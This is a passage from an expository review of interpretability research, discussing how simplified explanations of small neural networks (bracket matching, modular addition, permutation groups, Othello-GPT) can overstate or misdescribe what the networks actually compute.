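They measured an average δ of 5.69 across the attention heads of Gemma 2B, a Google language model, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. A head with that spread can give a single token at most about 7% of its attention on a file of this length.

They also trained a small network with a single attention head to find the largest of up to 16 items. Its accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Sharpening the attention at test time raised accuracy with 1,024 items to 57.7%, a modest improvement like the one Friedman and colleagues saw on deep brackets.

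Replacing softmax with one-hot attention can also make a model look worse. Veličković and colleagues point out that a head needs large weights to produce sharp attention, and that large weights encourage overfitting, which makes a wrong item more likely to score highest. When that happens, softmax still passes on some information about the right item, but one-hot attention discards it. Whether one-hot attention makes a model look better or worse therefore depends on which happens more often: the right position ranks first but the other positions outweigh it, or a wrong position ranks first but the rest of the attention makes up for it.

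### Computer code

To see whether the mismatch also occurs on a more practical task, Friedman and colleagues trained larger transformers to predict the next character in computer code. Each model had four layers with four attention heads per layer and was trained on about 200,000 Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. The researchers tested the models on new Java functions of the same kind, Java functions with deeper nesting, and functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go.

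Friedman and colleagues applied SVD to each head separately and measured how often the simplified model made the same prediction as the original, counting only characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the unseen languages, and it did not drop noticeably on deeply nested Java. They suggest that in human-written code, the surrounding text often indicates which bracket comes next, so a small distortion in one head matters less than it does in random bracket strings.

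The drop also depended on the kind of character. It was small for whitespace and Java keywords, which nearby text largely determines, and larger for closing brackets and for names that had already appeared in the function. For repeated names, one head stood out. Reducing its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16 left agreement at only 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the unseen languages.

This head seems to be part of an induction mechanism, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. If a function defines `userCount` and later contains `userC`, the mechanism raises the probability of `o`. This copying works in any programming language, but the mechanism has to find the exact place to copy from, and the results suggest that the head uses its weaker dimensions to do so. A researcher using the 16-dimensional version would underestimate how well the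 copying carries over to new languages.

These figures can't show whether a proxy is better than the model, because they cover only characters the model gets right, where any disagreement is a mistake by the proxy. Friedman and colleagues also measured agreement on characters the model got wrong. Agreement was lower there overall, but some of the disagreements may be corrections. The code experiments therefore show that the proxies get some characters wrong that the model gets right, but not how many of the model's errors they fix.

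Another experiment used SCAN, in which a network translates artificial commands into actions, such as "turn thrice" into TURN TURN TURN. One test used the verb "jump" in combinations absent from training. The network was about 99% accurate, and simplifying its heads caused no noticeable extra disagreement with the original. Earlier work had found that networks passing this test represent "jump" much like other verbs, so directions or clusters computed from the training data probably cover it too. The other test required longer action sequences than those in training. The network was about 60% accurate, and its simplified versions matched it slightly but consistently less well than on familiar lengths.

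### Narrow data and weakly represented features

Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures of SVD and clustering. The first is that both methods depend on the inputs used to fit them. The 1,000 sample strings are at most 10 levels deep, so SVD could discard a direction that matters only at depth 12, and no cluster center could represent that depth. When the researchers plotted the vectors for deeper strings along the directions found in training, the new depths appeared roughly where one would expect but overlapped more. The network may be separating them along directions that the projection dropped. If so, adding deeper strings to the sample should help.

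It might not help enough, because a feature can be present in the sample and still account for little of the variation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) studied this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. (Lampinen also co-wrote the bracket study.) They trained small networks without attention to report two facts about a list of 32 zeros and ones: the value of a particular entry, which was easy, and whether the sum of four other entries was odd or even, which was hard. The networks learned both perfectly and computed both answers from the same final layer with the same kind of calculation.

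To measure how strongly the network represented each feature, they predicted its activations from the feature's value and computed

variance explained = 1 − (squared prediction error) / (total squared variation).

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a network of this kind, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard feature only about 5%. The share of variance a feature explains is therefore a poor indicator of how much the network's behavior depends on it.

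The 2024 study also simplified a network using principal component analysis, a close relative of SVD. With only the top two components, the network identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to recover the hard feature. Dropping the top components instead had the opposite effect. This experiment resembles the bracket result if the features needed for unfamiliar structures and depths are weakly represented. Lampinen and colleagues consider their results only suggestive evidence for this explanation, because the two settings differ.

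Two factors account for most of the imbalance. Networks learn easy features first, and features learned early take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the difference but didn't remove it. Networks can also represent a hard feature in several non-equivalent ways, which spreads its variance over more dimensions. However, one family of image networks represented shape more strongly than color, even though color is easier to learn. In transformers that classified bracket strings, the maximum depth dominated one part of the network, and the type of the first bracket dominated another. So we can't assume that low-variance dimensions contain the harder features.

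Giving all dimensions equal importance wouldn't solve the problem either. The 2025 paper notes that in the two-feature network, all but two dimensions of the final representation must be irrelevant to the output, so ignoring variance would give noise as much weight as the hard feature. It also warns of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the signals that are easiest to detect and overlook others that affect behavior just as much.

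Interventions, in which researchers change an activation and observe the effect on the output, help only partly. In the two-feature network, changing the representation of either feature flipped only the corresponding answer, which confirms that the network uses both. But researchers usually choose what to change with tools such as principal component analysis, so they don't test features that those tools miss. A strong intervention can also mask other mechanisms and make the chosen one look like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues recommend characterizing the network's behavior as completely as possible and checking which parts the identified features don't explain.

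### What an attention pattern reveals about the algorithm

Using one-hot attention assumes that the head finds the last unmatched bracket. This was largely correct for the networks that Friedman and colleagues trained, but other transformers that match brackets just as accurately attend quite differently. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. All were at least 97% accurate on strings like those in training, yet most did not concentrate their attention on the last unmatched bracket. The attention patterns also varied with the random starting weights. On one test string, the average difference between the patterns of two trained networks was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on whether the networks received information about position,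 compared with 2.85 for random patterns.

They also proved why so many patterns can work. Their theorem covers two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Call exp(score) × *v* the contribution of a bracket to the second head's output, before the division that makes the weights sum to 1. To predict perfectly at every length, the contributions of each matched pair must cancel, apart from an average that a later rescaling step removes:

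contribution(opening bracket) + contribution(closing bracket) = 0.

The proof repeatedly inserts the same matched pair into a string. The correct prediction stays the same, since a completed pair doesn't affect what comes next. If the two contributions didn't cancel, the remainders would accumulate until they outweighed the information about the last unmatched bracket, and the network could no longer predict the right type.

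Attention spread equally over the whole string can satisfy this condition, so the head doesn't need to attend to any particular bracket. Suppose a round bracket that opens at depth 1 contributes the vector *a*, a square bracket that opens at depth 2 contributes *b*, and their closing brackets contribute −*a* and −*b*. After `([]`, the total is *a* + *b* − *b* = *a*. The MLP can use this total to predict `)`, because it shows that a round bracket is still open. Wen and colleagues confirmed that transformers with attention fixed to be uniform learn the task with over 99% accuracy, even though a plot of their attention would reveal nothing about brackets.

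Attention patterns can also look meaningful when they have nothing to do with the task. In a four-layer transformer trained to copy bracket strings unchanged, some heads attended neatly to closing brackets or to a single bracket type. The network doesn't need attention to copy, because the residual stream already carries each symbol to the output.

Friedman and colleagues' experiments help guard against this second mistake. Distorting the scores of the network's second head lowered accuracy on unseen structures, which wouldn't have happened if the network ignored that head. One-hot attention matched the network on all the strings within the training depth. Together, these results are good evidence that the position with the highest score determines the answer on such strings. They don't establish that the first layer counts depth in the way Yao and colleagues described, because the experiments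 on brackets simplified only the second head. Li and colleagues have since used attention patterns to predict which of two rules a network follows on new strings.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to transformers trained on ordinary text. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports what is, to its authors' knowledge, the first circuit for nested brackets found in such a model, but does not establish whether transformers learn algorithms similar to those people have written for them.

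### Larger models

Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time in small models, none with more than six layers. In practice, explanations often cover many heads and MLPs at once, and the researchers suggest that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger mismatches. They leave this, along with tests on large language models, to future work.

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models with a different experimental design. It examined how seven language models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, close brackets in short lines of code. Each prompt contained nested function calls that needed one to four closing brackets, and the models' vocabularies have a single token for each possible answer. All seven models were perfect when the answer was one or two brackets, but most did poorly on three or four, and the GPT-2 models never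 got four right.

They then looked at individual attention heads. Multiplying a head's output by the model's output matrix shows which tokens the head alone would rank highest. In CodeLlama-7b, one of the 1,024 heads ranked the token with the right number of brackets above the three other bracket tokens almost 100% of the time in all four cases. The full model, which chooses from its entire vocabulary, averaged 96%. An explanation based on this head alone would overstate the model's accuracy by almost four points, though the comparison is slightly generous to the head because it had fewer tokens to choose from.

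High accuracy in only one of the four cases is weak evidence that a head matches brackets. A head that always favors four closing brackets gets every four-bracket prompt right without matching anything. Most of the accurate heads and neurons that Rai and colleagues found were accurate in just one case, and very few components favored a token only when it was correct. The CodeLlama head is more convincing because the answer it favors changes with the prompt.

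Rai and colleagues conclude that these models fail because unreliable components outweigh reliable ones, and they tested this by amplifying the more reliable heads. Strengthening ten heads in GPT-2 XL raised its accuracy on three- and four-bracket prompts from 0% to about 100% without hurting the one- and two-bracket cases. Some heads could therefore already compute the right answer on prompts the model always got wrong. They caution that their artificial prompts may exaggerate the benefit. Amplifying heads helped much less with arithmetic, by about 20 points at most.

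## Modular addition: removing what the explanation leaves out

Adding two numbers modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can test a small network on all of them. They can test a bracket-matching network only on a sample, because bracket strings can be arbitrarily long. Modular addition has become a standard test bed for interpretability. In the best-known case, deleting everything the explanation didn't cover made the network perform slightly better.

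Addition modulo 113 keeps only the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on 30% of the possible input pairs. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

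### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places the numbers on circles, like the hours on a clock face, and adds them by adding angles. Let *p* be the modulus, *k* a whole number called the frequency, and *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. For each of a few frequencies, the network works as follows:

1. The embedding turns *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and does the same for *b*.
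2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and into the matching sine.
3. The output weights turn these into cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) for every candidate answer *c* and add up the results for all frequencies.

The score for each answer, called its logit, is therefore

logit(*c*) = Σ α(*k*) cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*),

where α(*k*) is the strength of frequency *k*. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here when *c* is the right answer. Take *p* = 7, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, with frequencies 1 and 2 at equal strength:

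| Candidate *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

The right answer is 1, since 8 leaves a remainder of 1. Either frequency alone would give 1 the highest score, but with a lead of only 0.38. Together they give it a lead of 1.60, because their runners-up differ. With *p* = 113, a single frequency would give the right answer a score of 1 and the runner-up 0.998, so the network needs several frequencies. The network Nanda and colleagues studied uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

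### Keeping only the key frequencies

For each candidate answer, the network's logits on all input pairs form a table with 113 rows and 113 columns. A Fourier transform rewrites each table as a sum of 12,769 waves. Nanda and colleagues set all but 40 of these waves to zero, keeping only ones from the five key frequencies, and measured the loss again. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the right answer, averaged over inputs, so lower is better. They also tried several other ways of replacing parts of the network with parts of the explanation.

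| Change to the network | Loss (× 10⁻⁷) | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 | |
| Replace 433 neurons with single-frequency formulas | 2.48 | +3% |
| Keep only ten directions in the MLP's activations | 1.19 | −50% |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.72 | −70% |
| Keep only the *a* + *b* terms in the neurons | 0.55 | −77% |
| Replace the logits with five fitted cosines | 0.47 | −80% |

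The ten directions are those the output weights use for the sines and cosines of the five key frequencies. When the researchers removed only those directions, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. This is strong evidence that the network depends on these frequencies.

The original network gets every test pair right, so the 70% drop in loss didn't correct any wrong answers. If the network got a single pair wrong, it would give the right answer a probability of at most one half, and that pair alone would add about 0.00008 to the average loss, more than 300 times the network's actual loss. The stripped version also gets every pair right, so agreement is 100%, the accuracy gap is zero, and the explanation overstates only how confident the network is.

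### What the remainder might be

Random noise alone can explain an improvement of this size. When the network is almost certain, its loss on a pair is roughly exp(−*m*), where *m* is the right answer's lead over the next-highest answer. Suppose the explained part always gives a lead of 16, and the remainder adds 2 on half the pairs and subtracts 2 on the other half. The loss rises much more on the pairs with a lead of 14 than it falls on the pairs with a lead of 18, so the average loss is 3.8 times what it would be with a constant lead of 16. Deleting the remainder would cut the loss by 73%, even though the remainder doesn't change the right answer's average lead.

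Nanda and colleagues instead emphasize leftover memorization. They deleted only the key frequencies at different points in training and measured the loss on the training pairs. A memorized table of answers should be spread thinly over all frequencies and so survive this deletion. For the first 1,400 passes, the network appeared to memorize. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it increasingly relied on the key frequencies, and the loss of the stripped version began to fall while the full network's test loss stayed flat. The test loss dropped only after that, as weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, removed the memorized part. Barez and colleagues report that a later theory of competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits correctly predicted further effects, including networks that lose their ability to generalize.

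These experiments are good evidence that memorization held the network back earlier in training. They don't establish that what remained after 40,000 passes was also memorized, because the mechanism itself can produce a remainder. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer and no attention. Each neuron responds to one frequency and gives a noisy signal, and neurons with evenly spread phases cancel much of each other's noise. The paper proves that the sum of these signals approximates a "flawed indicator function". Ideally, this function would be high for the right answer and low for all others.

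Their theory uses neurons that square their input, and for these we can work out the flaw. A neuron with phase φ receives cos(*wa*+φ) + cos(*wb*+φ), squares it, and multiplies the result by cos(*wc*+2φ) for each candidate *c*. The average over all phases is

½ cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) + ¼ cos(*w*(2*a*−*c*)) + ¼ cos(*w*(2*b*−*c*)).

The first term is the formula in the explanation. The other two favor the answers 2*a* and 2*b*. If the network uses every frequency equally, then for 3 + 5 the wrong answers 6 and 10 each get half as much support as 8. Deleting the last two terms would make the network more confident, but they are neither random noise nor memorized answers.

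The part an explanation leaves out can also help the network. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) repeated the restriction test on addition modulo 113, using four networks of each type. The average loss rose from 0.000016 to 0.0069 in networks without attention, and from 0.00000027 to 0.021 in transformers. A single network could account for most of each increase, but the deleted part was helping at least one network of each type.

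### Perfect waves from networks that fail

In all these networks the full model was already nearly perfect. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) applied a similar idealization to less accurate networks. These had one hidden layer of 256 neurons and were trained on addition modulo 97 with 30% of the pairs. In some runs, Swaroop replaced a share of the labels with random wrong answers. In networks trained on correct labels, most neurons' input weights followed square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, rather than smooth cosines.

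Swaroop then identified each neuron's strongest frequency and phases and replaced its weights with perfect waves. The table gives average accuracy on held-out pairs for the version with square waves in the input weights and cosines in the output weights.

| Wrong labels | Network | Idealized network | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.92% | −0.1 points |
| 5% | 92.70% | 99.77% | +7.1 points |
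| 10% | 55.18% | 99.45% | +44.3 points |
| 15% | 20.70% | 99.20% | +78.5 points |
| 30% | 0.40% | 95.8% | +95.4 points |

In the last row, the network's accuracy is below the 1% expected from guessing, and the network can agree with its idealized version on at most 4.6% of held-out pairs. The idealized version keeps only perfect waves, so it loses everything else in the weights, including whatever the network uses to reproduce wrong labels. It also gives all neurons the same strength, so weak traces of the algorithm count as much as strong ones.

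Swaroop concludes that the networks already contain much of the right algorithm before they can use it, and reports a control with random weights to rule out the possibility that the extraction itself supplies the algorithm. Networks that had only just memorized their training pairs support this conclusion, because their idealized versions already got a substantial share of other pairs right while the networks' own accuracy was near zero. The idealization is informative about what the weights contain, but anyone who used it to predict the network's answers on those pairs would almost always be wrong.

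### Clock and Pizza

A network can also do modular addition perfectly without adding angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the name Clock to the algorithm described by Nanda and colleagues, and found another, the Pizza. They compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention weights. Adding angles requires multiplying numbers that depend on *a* by numbers that depend on *b*. Ordinary attention can do this, but constant attention can only average the two embeddings.

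The Pizza algorithm works with that average, which is the midpoint between two points on the circle. For all pairs with the same sum, the midpoints lie on one line through the center, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. The logits for one frequency are

Clock: cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

The extra factor is small when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the center, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. Circles with other frequencies make up for this, since numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another.

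Zhong and colleagues used two measures to separate the algorithms:

- **Gradient symmetricity** compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of *a* and in the embedding of *b*. It is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients, and it should be close to 1 for the Pizza because averaging treats both inputs alike. The network with constant attention scored 99.37% and the one with ordinary attention 33.36%.
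- **Distance irrelevance** shows whether the right answer's logit depends on *a* − *b*. It is the average standard deviation of that logit among pairs with the same difference, divided by its standard deviation over all pairs. The scores were 0.17 for constant attention and 0.85 for ordinary attention. The researchers treat values below 0.4 as typical of the Pizza.

"The Clock and the Pizza" also fits both formulas to the logits of the constant-attention network, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explains about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. Someone who assumed the network used the Clock would attribute the remaining 25% to noise, but most of it is systematic and shows which pairs the network does worse on.

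Simplifying the embeddings lowered accuracy only for the Pizza network. When Zhong and colleagues kept only the six main directions of its embeddings, which contain three circles, its accuracy fell from 100% to 91.4%. With a single circle, it was 32.8%. The Clock network stayed at 100% with six directions.

The researchers blended constant and ordinary attention in different proportions and got networks on both sides of a fairly sharp transition. Some networks fell in between, and these may run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Many networks used no circles at all. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% validation accuracy had circular embeddings. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) makes the related point that even if a network can solve the task with waves, training need not produce them.

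A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), disputes the distinction. It argues that both types follow the same, more abstract procedure, modeled on the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem implies that the remainders after division by 7 and 13 determine any whole number from 0 to 90. A network's frequencies usually don't divide the modulus, so each narrows the answer to a set of similar candidates rather than an exact remainder. The right answer is the one in every set. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For *p* = 113, McCracken and colleagues prove that four random frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the right answer outscores every other by at least a tenth of its own score.

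*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four types and also examined two of Zhong and colleagues' models. The first MLP layer received almost the same midpoint pattern whether attention was constant or ordinary, and neither of the earlier measures always distinguished the two types. On average, though, gradient symmetricity differed strongly between them, so ordinary attention does change the computation somewhat. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, Nanda and colleagues had a good formula for the logits but were partly wrong about how the network computes them.

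### Multiplying permutations

A similar dispute arose over a harder task, multiplying permutations. A permutation rearranges a set of objects, and multiplying two permutations means carrying out one after the other. The 120 permutations of five objects form a group called S₅, in which any two elements combine to give an element of the group and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 112 also form a group under addition modulo 113. Unlike in addition, the order in which two permutations are multiplied can change the result.

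Chughtai and colleagues proposed one algorithm for all such groups. It uses a representation, which assigns a matrix ρ(*g*) to every element *g* so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. The network supposedly looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and computes

logit(*c*) = trace of ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*)ρ(*c*⁻¹),

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries and *c*⁻¹ is the inverse of *c*. The trace is largest when *c* is the right answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), so the formula includes the earlier one as a special case.

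The evidence from S₅ looked strong. Two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits and for nearly all of the embeddings. The researchers could recover the product matrices from the neuron activations, and replacing those neurons with exact matrix entries lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the more important representation raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55.

Stander, Yu and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). In their account, a typical neuron checks whether the product sends object *i* to place *j*. That happens if the first permutation moves *i* to some place and the second moves whatever is in that place to *j*. The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places for one permutation and the same values with opposite signs for the other,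 so the two values cancel if the places match. Otherwise their sum isn't zero, and the neuron or a partner with reversed signs lowers the scores of all answers that send *i* to *j*. The permutations that send *i* to *j* form a coset, and the 25 combinations of *i* and *j* are enough to identify any permutation.

Most of the earlier evidence fits this account too. For the main representation of S₅, the trace for a permutation equals the number of objects it leaves in place, minus one. The trace in the logit formula therefore counts the objects that *ab* and *c* send to the same place, again minus one. A network can get that count by multiplying matrices or by checking objects separately, and its logits will look the same. Deleting the representation would ruin both methods. Evidence of a lookup table of matrices or of matrix multiplication could have distinguished them, but Stander and colleagues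 found neither, except in a simple representation that only records whether a permutation is odd or even.

They then tested their account by changing the network. Reversing the sign of both inputs to the neurons left accuracy at 100%, and reversing only one reduced it to 0%, as they had predicted. The neurons use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which should let each neuron detect every mismatch, lowered the loss.

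These tests were also inconclusive. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated them on a network that the coset account cannot describe and got results in the same direction. They conclude that such interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but only weaker evidence for it.

Wu and colleagues' account combines the other two. In S₅, the matrices of the main representation shuffle five evenly spaced vectors among themselves. Each neuron measures where one of these vectors ends up along a fixed direction. The vector can end up in only five positions, so the neuron takes five values, as Stander and colleagues observed. The measurement is also a weighted sum of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. Both groups had described individual neurons correctly but not how the neurons work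 together. The combined account let Wu and colleagues guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 trained networks, while the coset account gave no useful guarantee for any. Many of the other networks also deviated from the combined account.

### When every input can be checked

Still, the 100 networks were essentially perfect, including those that none of the three accounts describes well. Wu and colleagues established this by running each network on all 14,400 pairs, which took 2.2 seconds on average. All three accounts imply that a trained network will give the right product, so an account can be wrong about the mechanism and still predict the answers correctly.

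This depends on the task having no inputs beyond the table. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which uses the same setup, trains on 40% of the pairs and tests on the other 8,640, and points out that the test pairs contain no new permutations, only new combinations of them. The task has no longer or deeper inputs on which the predictions of two accounts could diverge. Their predictions differ only about what happens when someone changes the network, for example by replacing ReLU.

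Running the network on every pair also shows immediately when an explanation predicts better behavior than the network has, as with Swaroop's noisy networks. Researchers who study arithmetic in large language models can't do this because there are far too many possible inputs.

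## Othello and arithmetic: one algorithm or many heuristics

When researchers can't check every input, they may take readable structure inside a network as evidence that it follows a general rule. This happened with a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello and with language models that add numbers. In both cases, researchers found internal vectors that fit a short, correct algorithm, but closer study revealed many partial rules, each covering a few squares or a certain range of numbers.

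### A board inside a move predictor

Two players play Othello on an 8-by-8 board, starting with four discs in the center. A legal move puts a disc on an empty square so that the new disc and another of the same color enclose a straight line of opposing discs, which then change color. A game record lists only the squares played. Because a disc can change color many times, working out its current color may require much of the game's history.

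Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from about 112,000 championship games. Neither received the rules or the layout of the board. On unseen games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the random-game version, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

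The researchers retrained the network without any game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%. *Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes from this that a lookup table of memorized games is an implausible explanation for the network's performance.

To find out whether the network represents the board, Li and colleagues used probes. A probe is a separate classifier that takes a network's activations and predicts some fact about the input, here whether a given square is black, white or empty. A linear probe multiplies the activation vector *h* by one learned vector per option and chooses the option with the highest score:

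score(option) = *w*(option) · *h*

Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Probes with an extra hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes work well when they classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Changing the labels raised accuracy from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. To see why, suppose the network stores +1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. A black disc is then +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so a probe can't identify black from this number alone.

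With 99.6% accuracy per square, the probe would get all 64 squares right on only about 77% of boards if its errors were independent.

A probe also can't establish that the network uses the information. Nanda and colleagues tested this by adding a multiple of a probe's direction to the residual stream:

*h′* = *h* + α · direction

To turn an opponent's disc into the current player's, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the network's activations. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per board, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone. Li and colleagues had obtained similar results by adjusting the activations step by step until a nonlinear probe reported the new board. Li's method worked even on boards that legal play can't produce, averaging 0.06 errors.

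These experiments led to a two-step account, summarized in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) goes further, describing such models as internalizing the rules of a complex system instead of merely memorizing patterns. It treats an ideal world model as a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves structure. In Othello, this would mean that updating the internal board for a move gives the same result as making the move on a real board and then encoding the new position.

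### Rules for individual squares

Nanda and colleagues themselves found a result that the two-step account doesn't explain. If the network derives legal moves from the board, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. But from about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common toward the end. It happened even when the researchers required only the squares that make each move legal to be correct. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions in this phase, so the network was still using it. The researchers suggest that Othello-GPT has several circuits, including simpler ones that work when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves.

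The network also can't update a board one move at a time, as a person would. That would take a layer for every move, but Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can have up to 60 moves.

In 2024, another group studied individual neurons and concluded that the network most likely computes the board with a "bag of heuristics". One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "belongs to the player who just moved". The neuron does not apply this rule elsewhere on the board. It responds regardless of who owned the discs on B4 and C4, so it sometimes pushes in the wrong direction, and later layers have to correct the result. The group could not rule out that the network also contains a more compact algorithm.

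In the second half of the network, the same group found 610 neurons that respond almost exclusively to arrangements that make one particular move legal. Each arrangement is a line of opposing discs between an empty square and a disc of one's own, and the whole board has 1,036 of them. A network that reliably detected all of them would always identify the legal moves from a correct board, so in a game this small, a long enough list of local rules is as accurate as the general rule.

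The two-step account therefore overstates the random-game model's accuracy on ordinary games by only 0.01 percentage points. But if the 2024 analysis is right, the account is wrong to suggest that the network has one rule for capturing discs and applies it everywhere.

### A decodable board and broken rules

The championship model is a much clearer case of an over-idealized explanation. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) first point out that making legal next moves is weak evidence of a world model, then test both versions of Othello-GPT. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without tracking the board.

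Their tests treat the game as a deterministic finite automaton, with boards as states. Two openings that lead to the same board must allow the same continuations. The compression test samples continuations that the model accepts after one such opening and checks whether it also accepts them after the other. The distinction test uses openings that lead to different boards and checks whether the model accepts the right continuations after one but not the other. A third test occasionally replaces the model's move with a random legal one, a "detour", and checks whether the rest of the game is valid. The table combines their results with those of Li and colleagues.

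| Test | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal top predictions | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Squares misread by the best nonlinear probe | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Compression (1 is perfect) | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Valid games, 1% detours | 66% | 99% |
| Valid games, 10% detours | 5% | 97% |

A probe can read the state of about nine in ten board squares from the championship model, yet the model soon makes illegal moves when detours take a game away from the moves it would choose. A player who follows the rules would complete every game legally, so describing the model as such a player overstates its success rate by 34 percentage points at a 1% detour rate and by 95 points at a 10% rate.

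The compression score may be too harsh, because a single rejected continuation counts as failure and a move counts as accepted only if the model gives it a probability above 1%. A model of expert play could reasonably give bad legal moves less than that. But the detour test has no such threshold, and the championship model fails it too. We can't tell from this comparison whether it fails because it was trained on expert play or because it was trained on far fewer games.

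Vafa and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a transformer trained on random routes through Manhattan. A linear probe identified the current intersection 99% of the time, and nearly all of the model's next turns were legal. Yet for half the states they tested, the model treated two routes to the same state differently.

The random-game model passed all these tests. The later paper *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection. Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained new Othello models, then fine-tuned them on small sets of games. They assigned each board a random label of 0 or 1, so games that reached the same board always had the same label. A model that relies on the board should make the same prediction for other games that end in the same position, and should not consistently make the same prediction for different boards.

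On a scale from 0 to 1, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, and an untrained transformer scored almost the same (0.71). For distinguishing different boards, it scored 0.62, while the untrained one scored 0.84. So learning to play had not made it more likely to use the board in a new task. When the researchers fine-tuned models to report the board, some reported a wrong position that had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The researchers conclude that the models often recover "enough of" the board to find the next move.

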